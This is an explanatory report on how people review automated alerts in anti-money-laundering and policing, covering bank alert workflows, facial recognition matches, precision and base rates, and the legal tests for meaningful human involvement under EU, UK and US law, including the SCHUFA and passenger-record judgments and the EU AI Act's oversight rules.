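# Human review of automated alerts in policing and anti-money laundering: who reviews, and with what competence

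## Automated alerts and the kinds of human review

Banks, police forces and financial intelligence units (FIUs, the national bodies that receive and analyse reports of suspicious transactions) use software to flag people and events that may deserve attention. A bank's software might flag a run of cash deposits. Police systems might flag a number plate, the sound of a gunshot, or a face on a street camera that resembles one on a police list. Each flag is an alert. The person who examines it is the reviewer, and the recorded outcome (closed, escalated, reported, acted on) is its disposition.

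Such software is often wrong, and an alert can lead to a closed account, a criminal investigation or an arrest. Laws and internal rules therefore often require a person to review an alert before anyone acts on it. The term "human review" covers very different kinds of work. Some reviewers spend most of a day on one alert, others spend a few seconds, and in some designs the reviewer sees only a sample of alerts that the software has already closed.

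### From a bank's software to the police

Anti-money laundering law requires banks and certain other businesses ("obliged entities" in European usage) to monitor their customers and report suspicions. The FFIEC, the council of US federal bank regulators, describes the steps in detail in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, which bank examiners use. The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money laundering statute.

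Suppose a café owner deposits $9,400, $9,700 and $9,200 in cash on three consecutive days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people sometimes split a sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report, which is called structuring. The bank's software has a rule for this pattern, so it issues an alert. Other systems use no fixed rule and instead compare the account with its own history or with those of similar customers.

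A first analyst opens the alert and compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the café. Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a software vendor's guide, puts this first look at five to ten minutes. If the analyst finds, for example, that the café ran a stall at a festival that week, she closes the alert and records why. If nothing explains the cash, she escalates the alert to a senior analyst, who reviews the transaction history, the customer's profile and the other parties to the payments. The guide puts this second review at two to eight hours. The vendor's figures are round numbers rather than measurements, but they give an idea of how much more attention an escalated alert gets.

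The senior analyst's findings go to a final decision maker, usually the bank's reporting officer, though the FFIEC also allows for a committee. The bank must file a suspicious transaction report (STR; in the United States and the United Kingdom, a suspicious activity report) when it has reason to suspect that activity of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or structuring. The FFIEC calls the decision to file inherently subjective and tells examiners to concentrate on the bank's process. Examiners should not criticise a bank that followed its procedures and decided against filing, unless the failure to file is significant or the bank acted in bad faith. Under FFIEC procedures, examiners test the process by following an alert through it from start to finish.

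The bank must send the report to FinCEN, the American FIU, within 30 days, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period begins when a person concludes, after an appropriate review, that the deposits are suspicious, not when the software flags them. The deadline therefore sets no fixed limit on how long an alert may wait for review. The FFIEC asks only that the review be completed in a "reasonable period of time". In an emergency, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

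FIU staff then analyse the report and pass what seems useful to investigators. Unlike the first analyst, who saw the alert and the bank account, the FIU analyst and the police officer see a bank employee's written explanation of why the deposits looked wrong, perhaps with a file of transactions attached. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, because investigation is the job of law enforcement. It is also not allowed to tell the café owner about the report, so the person best placed to explain the cash may never learn that it was questioned.

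Supervisors elsewhere expect a similar sequence. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's *Procedures for the Reporting of Suspicious Transactions* require employees to review unusual activity and escalate it where appropriate, under a documented process for closing the alert or reporting the transaction.

### From a camera to an officer on the street

Live facial recognition goes through the same stages in minutes. The software turns each passing face into a numerical template, compares it with templates made from a watchlist, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines an alert in *Terminology* (2022) as the notification that follows when a score exceeds the threshold, which the police can adjust. In a step the College calls adjudication, an engagement officer on the ground, with help from a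 system operator, then compares the two images and decides whether to approach the passer-by.

Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes two such alerts during a Metropolitan Police operation in Victoria, central London, with a watchlist of about 17,000 people. Within an hour the system alerted an officer in the control van, and officers stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said he was on the list because of court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, after a second alert, two officers handcuffed another man and took him into custody. The first case shows that a correct match may give officers no reason to arrest.

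The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration enforcement at ports, forbids officers to treat a stop as the automatic consequence of an alert. The operator may favour a stop, but the engagement officer must make the final decision and must personally be satisfied that the faces match. At present the ports add a further check, in which a police officer reviews the image first and refers a match to an immigration officer, who reviews it again before a colleague approaches the passenger. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses such double checks. A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer can be influenced by it. Having the two reviewers judge separately avoids this.

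A mistaken match can still lead to a police stop. The BBC reported that a live facial recognition camera wrongly identified Shaun Thompson in February 2024, and that he described being stopped as "intimidating". The Met's director for the technology told Reuters that no false alert had ever led to an arrest, but that assurance does not cover stops such as Thompson's.

### False alerts, missed cases and precision

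An alert system can err by flagging something innocent (a false positive) or by missing a case it should have flagged (a false negative). With a lower alert threshold, the system catches more genuine cases but also flags more innocent ones. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct.

Precision is easy to misjudge because it depends heavily on how rare the genuine cases are. A hypothetical bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its software flags 90% of the illicit transactions and 2% of the rest.

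| | Illicit | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 900 / 20,880, or about 4.3%, so roughly one alert in 23 is correct, even though the software catches nine in ten illicit transactions. The base rate, the proportion of all transactions that are illicit, is so low that the 2% of legitimate transactions flagged by mistake far outnumber the 90% of illicit ones flagged correctly. If the bank raises the threshold so that the software flags 80% of illicit transactions and 1% of the rest, precision rises only to about 7.4%, and missed cases double to 200. Even a tenfold cut in the original number of false alerts, with no loss of correct ones, would leave precision at 31%.

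Reviewers therefore spend most of their day on false alerts. At the vendor's figure of five to ten minutes each, a first look at all 20,880 alerts takes between 1,740 and 3,480 hours. An analyst who reviews 60 a day can expect two or three to be correct, and if the alerts arrive in random order, a given run of 20 has about a 41% chance of being entirely false. Analysts will reasonably learn to expect an innocent explanation. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 96% of the time but would miss every illicit transaction in the queue, so a bank that measures reviewers by the share of their decisions that are correct learns almost nothing about whether they can spot a crime.

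Police statistics use a different denominator. The College of Policing counts false alerts as a share of all the people who walk past the camera. In its simplified example, the system recognises nine out of ten people on the watchlist and produces one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, a rate of 0.1%. At those rates, if a crowd of 10,000 included ten people on the watchlist, officers would receive nine correct alerts and about ten false ones. More than half the alerts would be wrong, even with a false alert rate of 0.1%.

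The Met's reported results are far better than that example. Reuters reports 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces over a year, or about one in 300,000. A rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 3,000 false alerts. However, precision can't be calculated from these figures without the total number of alerts.

Both fields also have trouble establishing which alerts were correct. An operator can label a police alert false by comparing the two images, but the College calls a false alert *confirmed* only after officers have engaged the person. A bank seldom confirms whether an alert was correct. Its records show which alerts led to reports, but a report records only a suspicion, so a "precision" calculated from the bank's own decisions measures how often its staff agreed with the software.

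### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Designers and regulators usually describe the reviewer's role with three labels. A common starting point in Europe is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent High-Level Expert Group. The group defined *human in the loop* as a person's ability to intervene in every decision cycle of the system, and said that this is often neither possible nor desirable. *Human on the loop* meant that a person could intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. *Human in command* meant that a person could oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

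Everyday usage has since become narrower. In AI Forum NZ's guidance, *Define Human Oversight Points*, a human in the loop may need to approve each decision before anyone acts on it, and a human on the loop watches the system's behaviour in real time. The narrowing matters because a system with an override button that nobody presses satisfies the 2019 wording. The narrower meaning is more useful for alerts. With a human in the loop, nothing follows from an alert until that person decides, whereas with a human on the loop, the system proceeds by default unless the person monitoring it steps in.

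*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) assigns the labels by level of risk. It puts a human in the loop for high- and medium-risk systems and a human on the loop for low-risk ones, among which it includes financial fraud detection. Having a human on the loop may suit a tool that blocks a card payment within a second, but it does not describe the café owner's alert, which produces no report until a person decides to file one.

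One system can also contain all three arrangements, so the labels fit particular decisions better than whole products. In a Home Office deployment, the engagement officer is in the loop because no stop happens without that officer's decision. The operator is on the loop when monitoring how the system performs, and must tell the commander of any concern. Two people are in command: the authorising officer, who decides beforehand whether the operation is necessary and proportionate, and the commander, known as Silver, who may suspend or end it at any time.

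### The settings that distinguish one design from another

Two designs with the same label can work very differently, depending on which alerts trigger a review and what happens if nobody acts. The trigger may be every alert, only those above a certain score, or a sample. If nobody acts on a bank alert, the bank files no report, and if an officer ignores a face match, the passer-by walks on. Inaction favours the person flagged in both cases, but it harms them when a payment has been blocked, because the payment stays blocked.

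Reviewers also need enough time, and how much depends on what they are judging. The EDPS compares checking that a picture shows a person driving, which is quick, with judging whether it shows an offence. Bank staff reviewing a pattern of deposits face a task closer to the second and may have days to do it, but an engagement officer has only until the passer-by leaves the area.

Designs also differ in whether the reviewer sees the software's score before forming a view. Under the Metropolitan Police policy for retrospective searches, in which officers compare a stored image with a library of faces, the trained user sees the possible matches in ranked order, with their similarity scores, before judging any of them. The EDPS describes the reverse order, used in some radiology departments, in which the clinician records a judgement before seeing the machine's. This may reduce automation bias,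 the tendency to follow an automated output instead of examining the evidence oneself, and it lets an auditor see how often the machine's output changed the reviewer's mind. It also takes more time, which a street operation may not have.

Kinds of review also differ in who may override the software, on paper and in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The authority to dismiss an alert can also differ from the authority to act on it. The first analyst to review an alert at a bank can often close it alone but needs a superior's agreement to report it, so closing it takes less effort.

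Later checks depend on what the reviewer recorded. The Home Office requires the operator to record every alert, an assessment of it, the decision whether to stop the person, and the outcome of any stop. US banks have more discretion. According to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), a short statement of the decision is enough in most cases, with more documentation for complex ones. This saves hours across thousands of routine closures, but a line such as "consistent with customer profile" doesn't show whether the analyst studied the profile.

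### Two designs that strain the labels

An analyst might see each alert with a recommended disposition and a button to approve it, and approve 400 a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that allows 72 seconds per alert. This is formally a human-in-the-loop design because no alert leaves the queue without her click, but if she approves whatever the software recommends, the results are the same as if the bank had removed her. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation" and argues that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it ran on its own. Whether the law counts such a click as a human decision is a separate question.

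To tell whether a reviewer is checking alerts carefully, someone has to establish the right answers independently and measure how she handles alerts where the software was wrong. Speed alone does not prove carelessness, since seventy-two seconds may be plenty to see that the person on a sanctions list is forty years older than the customer. A high rate of agreement with the software does not prove it either. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish police tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure could reflect careful officers using an accurate tool or officers who had stopped checking.

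Reviewers often approve automated outputs without properly checking them because of how their employer runs the work. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare claims, staff were formally responsible for validating the automated debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that rewarded the number of notices issued.

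In the second design, the software closes low-scoring alerts itself and a person checks a sample. If the software at the invented bank closed the 12,000 lowest-scoring of its 20,880 alerts, including 60 that were in fact illicit, the analysts would face 8,880 alerts, of which 840 would be correct. The precision of the alerts they review would more than double, to about 9.5%. This may also give them the time that the analyst with 400 alerts lacked.

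A 2% sample of the closed alerts contains 240 alerts, including on average 1.2 of the 60 illicit ones. There is about a 30% chance that it contains none of these, in which case even a perfect reviewer would report that the software had made no mistakes. The EDPS points out that sampling happens after the decision has taken effect and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. Here, that would mean drawing more of the sample from alerts just below the cut-off.

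"On the loop" overstates the human oversight in this arrangement. The person can reopen a closure that falls in the sample, but nobody monitors the other 11,760 alerts. More accurately, the bank has people in the loop for high scores, but for low scores it has automated the decision and added quality control.

### What no reviewer sees

In all of these designs, the reviewer starts from what the software flagged. The invented bank's 100 missed transactions therefore never reach a reviewer, however much care, time or authority the reviewer has.

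The gap can come from a single badly chosen setting. The FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose filter for structuring reacts only to daily cash above $10,000, although structuring typically means staying just below that sum. At such a bank, the café owner's three deposits would have raised no alert. Even if its analysts handled every alert perfectly, their records would not show the problem. A bank that adjusts its thresholds using only its reviewers' dispositions will therefore learn where the software flags too much, but not where it flags too little.

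Searching the unflagged transactions at random is impractical. In the invented bank, about one in 9,800 of them is illicit, so at five minutes each an analyst would need more than 800 hours, on average, to find one. Banks instead rely on other sources, such as referrals from branch staff and enquiries from law enforcement. The FFIEC also expects them to test their filters periodically and have someone independent validate them, but it accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction.

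Police forces can estimate missed alerts more directly for facial recognition. They put officers and staff on a special watchlist, which the College of Policing calls a Blue Watchlist, send them through the crowd, and count how many the system recognises. This gives an estimate of missed alerts because the testers know who walked past. A bank can similarly run known laundering patterns through its software, but that tests only the patterns somebody has already thought of.

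## When a human review counts as meaningful in law

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. This includes decisions where a reviewer merely clicks "approve", and the organisation then needs a specific legal ground for the decision and must give the person affected a way to challenge it. The restriction does not apply if the reviewer takes a real part in the decision, so lawyers have to work out how much a reviewer must do for the involvement to count.

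### The rule for banks and the rule for police

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble's example is a website that automatically refuses a credit application. Organisations may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone.

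The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, rather than the GDPR, covers police forces when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. It applies through the national laws that implement it. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it makes no exception for consent or contract. Officers who arrest someone after a face match therefore fall under Article 11, while a bank that closes an account after an alert falls under Article 22.

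Neither article defines the human involvement that takes a decision outside the rule. The usual test comes from guidelines revised in 2018 by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and say the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token involvement, such as having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result. The guidelines do not bind courts.

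A reviewer's authority must cover the outcome that would harm the person flagged. The first analyst at a bank usually has this authority, because she can close an alert alone. The Polish employment advisers described earlier formally had it, but some of their managers forbade them to use it. Competence is harder than authority to establish from an organisation chart. An officer who is allowed to reject a face match but cannot reliably compare two faces has authority without competence. A reviewer who has both may still lack the time or documents to reach a different result from the software's.

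### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended Article 22 to an earlier stage of the process in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit information company, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether a person will repay. It told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

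The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants a loan. SCHUFA had argued that the score was only a preparatory step and that the bank's refusal was the decision, but the court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. On the effect on the borrower, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

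The judges also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, and the bank generally could not explain a score whose workings it did not know. The ruling still allows scoring of this kind, but only under one of the exceptions in Article 22 and with the safeguards. The CJEU also described the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never objects.

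An analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome rested on the German court's finding about how banks behave. The CJEU did not itself examine how loan officers used the scores. A court with evidence that banks often lent to people with poor scores could reach the opposite result about the same software.

### Whether the same reasoning catches an alert

Police and banks also receive outputs that other people's software, or their own, has produced, and sometimes they almost always follow them. An argument that SCHUFA covers such alerts needs four premises:

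1. An alert about a person can be a "decision", because the CJEU includes the result of a calculation in that term.
2. Software produces the alert without meaningful human involvement.
3. The people who receive the alert rely on it so strongly that it determines what they do.
4. What they do has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

If all four hold, the alert is itself a solely automated decision, even if a person acts on it afterwards. The premise about software is usually easy to satisfy. It does not matter whether matching a face to a watchlist counts as "profiling", because Article 22 covers automated processing in general and mentions profiling only as one form of it.

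Reliance is the premise that fails most often. At the invented bank in the previous section, about one alert in 23 was correct, and analysts who work properly would close nearly all the rest. When reviewers dismiss more than nine alerts in ten, an alert does not determine the outcome. The argument is much stronger for the analyst who approves 400 recommended dispositions a day, because there the recommendation does determine the outcome. A lawyer would challenge that recommendation rather than the original alert.

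The 95% agreement with the Spanish VioGén tool resembles the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA, but agreement alone does not prove reliance. The CJEU's terms, "draws strongly" and "determining role", describe reliance, while the evidence it accepted was about how often refusals followed poor scores. Reliance seems the better test, because if frequency alone were enough, a tool would become more suspect in law as it became more accurate. To rebut a claim of reliance, a bank or police force would need evidence that its reviewers examine cases independently, such as records of the alerts they rejected and why.

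The number of organisations involved also matters, because the CJEU was concerned about the gap that arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A bank that runs its own monitoring software holds both the alert and the customer's file, so the customer has one organisation to question, and a court can ask whether the bank's own review was meaningful. The closest parallel to SCHUFA is a company that sells risk flags about individuals to banks that then refuse them as customers.

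The effect on the person also varies. A blocked salary payment or a closed account can clearly be significant. The effect of a suspicious transaction report is less clear, because the FIU may do nothing with it and the customer may never find out. The bank would argue that a report only starts an inquiry, but the CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly because a preparatory act can determine what follows. In policing, an arrest clearly has an adverse legal effect, but it is debatable whether a two-minute street stop is significant enough.

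The argument is therefore strongest for flags that almost always lead to a blocked payment or a closed account, and weak for a first alert in a bank's queue. For police, it also depends on a court applying SCHUFA's reading of Article 22 to Article 11. That would be a modest step because the key words are the same in both articles, but the court in SCHUFA did not decide the question.

Even a successful claim would not necessarily stop the practice, because EU or national law can authorise solely automated decisions. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example, and the EU's anti-money laundering regulation has its own rule on human intervention. But the CJEU requires any authorising law to let the person obtain human intervention and challenge the decision, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that a bank may not tell a customer about a report.

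### Passenger records: what a review has to contain

A year before SCHUFA, the CJEU (2022) set out in unusual detail what human reviewers of automated matches must do. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian human rights association challenged Belgium's law on passenger name records (PNR), the booking data that airlines hold. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these data to a national passenger information unit before a flight. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria the unit has set in advance to identify suspicious travel patterns.

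A member of the unit's staff must then review each positive match individually "by non-automated means". The unit may pass the passenger's data to the police or another competent authority only after this review. The directive also bars those authorities from relying only on the automated processing to take a decision that significantly harms someone, so they must use human judgement as well.

The CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly and relied heavily on human review. The software works on data that nobody has verified, so it inevitably makes mistakes. According to the judgment, individual review in 2018 and 2019 showed that the match was wrong for at least five out of six people identified. The judges concluded that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on staff properly verifying the results.

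The CJEU attributed the five-in-six figure to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) on the directive. A letter from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, gives the Commission's percentages for 2019. The software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed 0.11% of all passengers on to the authorities. Reviewers therefore dropped about 81% of the flagged passengers, slightly less than the 83% that five in six implies, and the difference is too large to come from rounding.

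On these percentages, at most 81% of matches in 2019 would have been wrong, because a unit may also drop a correct match that calls for no action. The judgment's "at least" is therefore slightly too strong for that year, though the point about frequent errors stands. Both figures also depend on the reviewers' own judgements, so they measure how often staff disagreed with the software, but not how many genuine suspects staff wrongly cleared.

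Because so many matches are false, the CJEU limited reviewers' discretion. Member States must lay down clear and precise rules for reviewers, and each unit must set objective review criteria. Staff must use these criteria to check whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the processing was discriminatory. The crime must also have at least an indirect link with air travel. If the review finds nothing that supports a reasonable suspicion, or staff have reason to think the result is discriminatory, the unit must not pass the data on.

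Units must also document the processing, including the human review, so that others can verify that it was lawful. A note reading "reviewed, no concern" would hardly allow that, since it omits the criteria the reviewer applied. The national data protection authority, the unit's data protection officer and the unit itself must all have the staff and resources for their checks.

When the human review and the software disagree, the authorities must, where applicable, prefer the human result. The person affected must be able to understand how the assessment criteria, the programs and the reviewers' criteria work, so that they can decide whether to go to court, but they need not be shown them during the administrative procedure. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them.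 The person must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake.

The CJEU also limited the kind of software a unit may use. Because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, it rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. A model that engineers train once and then freeze might be allowed under that reading. But the judges also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, the individual review may become pointless and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court. This second objection applies to any opaque model, including a frozen one.

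The judgment interprets one directive about air passengers, so it does not directly bind a bank or a police force with street cameras. It also concerned continuous, untargeted surveillance of everyone who flies, and a more targeted tool might justify lighter safeguards. Still, the judges based their requirements on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as well as the directive, and high error rates and discrimination also occur outside airports. A court assessing another state-run alert system would therefore have good reason to ask for similar criteria and records. The judgment offers less guidance on the reviewers themselves, because the CJEU set no minimum time for a review and no qualifications for reviewers.

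### The United Kingdom's statutory test

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may specify cases that do or do not qualify, in regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. The provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

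The Act also relaxed the general rule. Organisations may now take significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data. Organisations also may not take a significant decision by software alone when they process the data on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground that includes preventing and detecting crime.

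Police follow a parallel set of rules in the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*, which count a decision as significant only if its effect is adverse. Face matching uses sensitive data, so a force may take a significant decision on a match without meaningful human involvement only if the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. Where a significant decision does not use sensitive data, police may take it without meaningful human involvement if they apply the usual safeguards.

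Police can also dispense with those safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect public security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Human review can therefore come after the decision has taken effect. If the police have told the person nothing, an officer's later reconsideration may be the only check, and the officer will do so without hearing the person's side.

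The test is looser for the intelligence services. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An override that reviewers never use would apparently be enough to stop a decision counting as entirely automated, although it would be poor evidence of meaningful involvement under the police rules.

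The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has been drafting *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, its guidance on the new test. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the draft proposes a broad definition of "decision" that covers a conclusion or outcome. Some alerts could therefore count as decisions, provided they have a significant effect. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish the final version over the summer. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

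The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, a duty that took effect on 12 May 2026. Mondaq does not expect the code to apply before 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, which gives it more legal weight than the guidance.

Evidence from recruitment suggests that organisations misjudge their own position under this test. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably taking solely automated decisions. Many had described their tools as decision support, but in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The sample was small and covered hiring rather than policing. But a bank could easily make the same mistake,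 since a recommended disposition with an "approve" button also looks like decision support.

An organisation that has a reviewer still has duties. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), which a London public-sector innovation body and a law firm wrote for the capital's councils, distinguishes two legal functions of human review. Review can determine whether a decision is solely automated, and wider data protection law can require review when a decision is not solely automated. The report advises that the review should be timely, meaningful and competent in both cases.

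### American warrants and files that nobody has opened

In the United States, courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no person viewed. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant for a search, but it does not restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a company's search without a warrant as long as they go no further than the company did. Whether a company employee viewed the file can therefore affect whether police need a warrant to open it.

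Most of these cases concern child sexual abuse images. An email provider calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file's contents, and compares it with the hashes of images that an employee has judged illegal. A match means the two files are almost certainly the same. The provider reports the match to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards it to the police.

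In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images attached to Wilson's emails, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. An investigator then opened them without a warrant and used a description of them to obtain search warrants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. Google's report had given only a general category for the images, and the investigator learned what they showed by opening them. A Google employee had once viewed matching images, but those had not come from Wilson's email. A year earlier, a California appeals court had upheld the same search in Wilson's state prosecution.

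In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that a hash match alone did not allow police to open the file without a warrant. It still allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) had held that police could open such files without a warrant, reasoning that the match had already made the contents virtually certain and the officer merely confirmed what the company knew.

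The disagreement is over whether an employee's earlier look at one copy of an image counts as a look at every copy. The argument that it does depends on the hash being reliable, which it usually is, and on the employee having judged the original correctly, which the hash cannot establish. Requiring a warrant should also be a fairly small burden on police, since a reliable match will often be enough to persuade a judge to issue one. However, a warrant protects little privacy if the officer sees only an image whose contents are already virtually certain.

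The reasoning in *Reddick* and *Miller* would be hard to extend to software that predicts whether a new image is illegal, because no employee would have seen any copy of the image and the officer would be the first person to check the prediction. Under *Wilson* and *Maher*, a company can remove the need for a police warrant by having an employee open the file before reporting it. Human review then makes it easier for the state to view the file, whereas under the European rules it protects the person flagged.

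The question of whether human review was meaningful seldom arises for bank alerts. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in the records their bank keeps about them, so investigators do not need a warrant to read a suspicious activity report, whether or not an analyst examined the transactions first.

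## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and the alert tools it leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates software rather than individual decisions, as data protection law does. It requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, whether or not a decision made with them counts as solely automated. In policing and banking, these are the systems whose intended use appears on a list in the Act. The list includes facial recognition that picks people out of a crowd. According to draft guidelines from the European Commission, it leaves out number plate readers, gunshot detectors and most software that looks for suspicious transactions.

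### Who designs the oversight and who staffs it

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

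The amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of possible automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
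- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The provider only has to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual or on the screen might be enough, even if reviewers went on approving wrong alerts. The word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph could be read as requiring the provider to have evidence that typical users catch errors, but the article sets no such test.

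Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. The deployer can organise its own staff as it chooses, and the article sets no minimum time per alert and no qualification for reviewers.

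If a face recognition product displays a name and the word "match" but not the two photographs, even a well-trained officer cannot check the result, and the provider is at fault. If the product shows both photographs but the police force gives officers three seconds per alert, or supervisors discourage rejections as some managers did in the Polish employment offices, the force, as deployer, is at fault.

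### The postponement to December 2027

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and law enforcement. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Most of the standards are still unfinished, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

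Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a system is on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model rather than the individual copy, so a supplier that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones afterwards. The exemption has no end date for private deployers, but it ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A police force could therefore use an unchanged face recognition product without Article 14 applying until six years after the Act entered into force.

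### The two-person rule for face matches

Article 14(5) adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The rule covers live cameras and later searches of stored images. It does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport.

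The deployer may not take any "action or decision" on the basis of such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Action" is broader than the significant decisions that data protection law restricts, and seems to include walking up to a passer-by because of a match.

Under Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the two people who "separately" carry out the check may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log each verification automatically. The recital does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. An EU police force that copied the London arrangement, in which a system operator and an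 engagement officer both look at the match, would probably satisfy the rule as long as each recorded a confirmation.

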